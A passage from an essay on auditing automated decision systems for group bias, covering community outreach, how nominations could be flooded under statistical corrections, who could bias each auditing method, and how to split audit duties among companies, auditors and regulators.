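Organisers can go to communities instead of waiting for them to come forward. *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (2026) describes an effort to design auditing tools with teachers in Hawai'i. It points out that companies often hire online crowdworkers to stand in for users, which may not produce the best results. Crowdworkers may not resemble the people a system affects, and may not know what harm would look like in a Hawaiian classroom. Companies also have to be able to use what people tell them. Deng and colleagues (2025) interviewed users and developers and built WeAudit, a system meant to turn users' observations into reports that developers can act on.

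Even good outreach will miss some people, such as those who do not know that software made the decision. A search can partly make up for this, because it does not depend on anyone complaining.

### Flooding

If anyone can nominate a group, a company could arrange for thousands of pointless nominations. Under a Bonferroni correction, each one would increase the gap that every other group needs for significance. Suppose 20 organisations nominate one group each, and each group has 100 members and a selection rate near 50%. A gap has to reach about 15 percentage points to be significant. If one organisation then adds 10,000 more groups, the required gap for the original 20 rises to about 23 points.

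The auditor can avoid this by giving each organisation a share of the permitted false alarms. With 20 organisations and a total of 5%, each gets 0.25%. One that submits 10,000 groups has to divide its 0.25% among them, while the bar for the other 19 stays at 15 points. A company could still set up front organisations to get more shares, so the auditor would have to check who is applying.

To handle large numbers of submissions, the bounty instead tells each participant only whether a submission passed, which limits how much anyone can learn about the held-back data. Increasing the number of submissions from a thousand to a million raises the amount of data the proof requires by only 65%. Flooding is therefore manageable for either method, and probably a smaller problem than people not taking part because they never hear about the audit.

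### Who could bias each method

| Method | Who could bias it | How they might do it | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| List set by law | Lobbyists and legislators | Keep an awkward group out of the law | Public comments and drafts |
| List chosen by the auditor | The auditor, or the company that pays | Drop or merge groups, or move a boundary | A plan filed before anyone sees the data |
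| Search | Whoever sets it up | Leave out columns, raise the minimum size, or retry random splits | Published settings and code, with results for a range of settings |
| Open nomination | The organiser, or well-organised participants | Ignore some nominations, or flood the audit with others | A public record of every nomination and its result |

Anyone can compare a list with the plan or look up a nomination in a public record, but checking a search requires the log, the code and some expertise. If nobody outside the company has the log, publishing the search settings achieves much less, and a search could be easier to abuse than a list fixed by law.

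Who should run a search depends partly on who has a reason to manipulate it. A company that searches for its own mistakes, with no plan to publish a verdict, has little reason to cheat and should choose whatever settings find the most mistakes. When the purpose is to reassure the public, the company should not choose the settings, because it can try them all in private and pick the ones that find the least. An auditor paid by the company also has a reason to choose favorable settings, though a weaker one. A regulator is more independent but may lack the skill or the will to run the search well, as New York City's weak enforcement of Local Law 144 suggests.

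Dividing the work among several parties would reduce the need to trust any one of them. Outsiders would nominate groups before the audit began. An independent auditor would then publish the code, the settings and the starting number for the random splits. Where the law keeps sensitive data inside the company, as Article 4a of the AI Act appears to do, the company would run the code itself and return only totals. The company could still run the code on a doctored log, so a regulator with the power to inspect the original records would have to repeat some of the runs.
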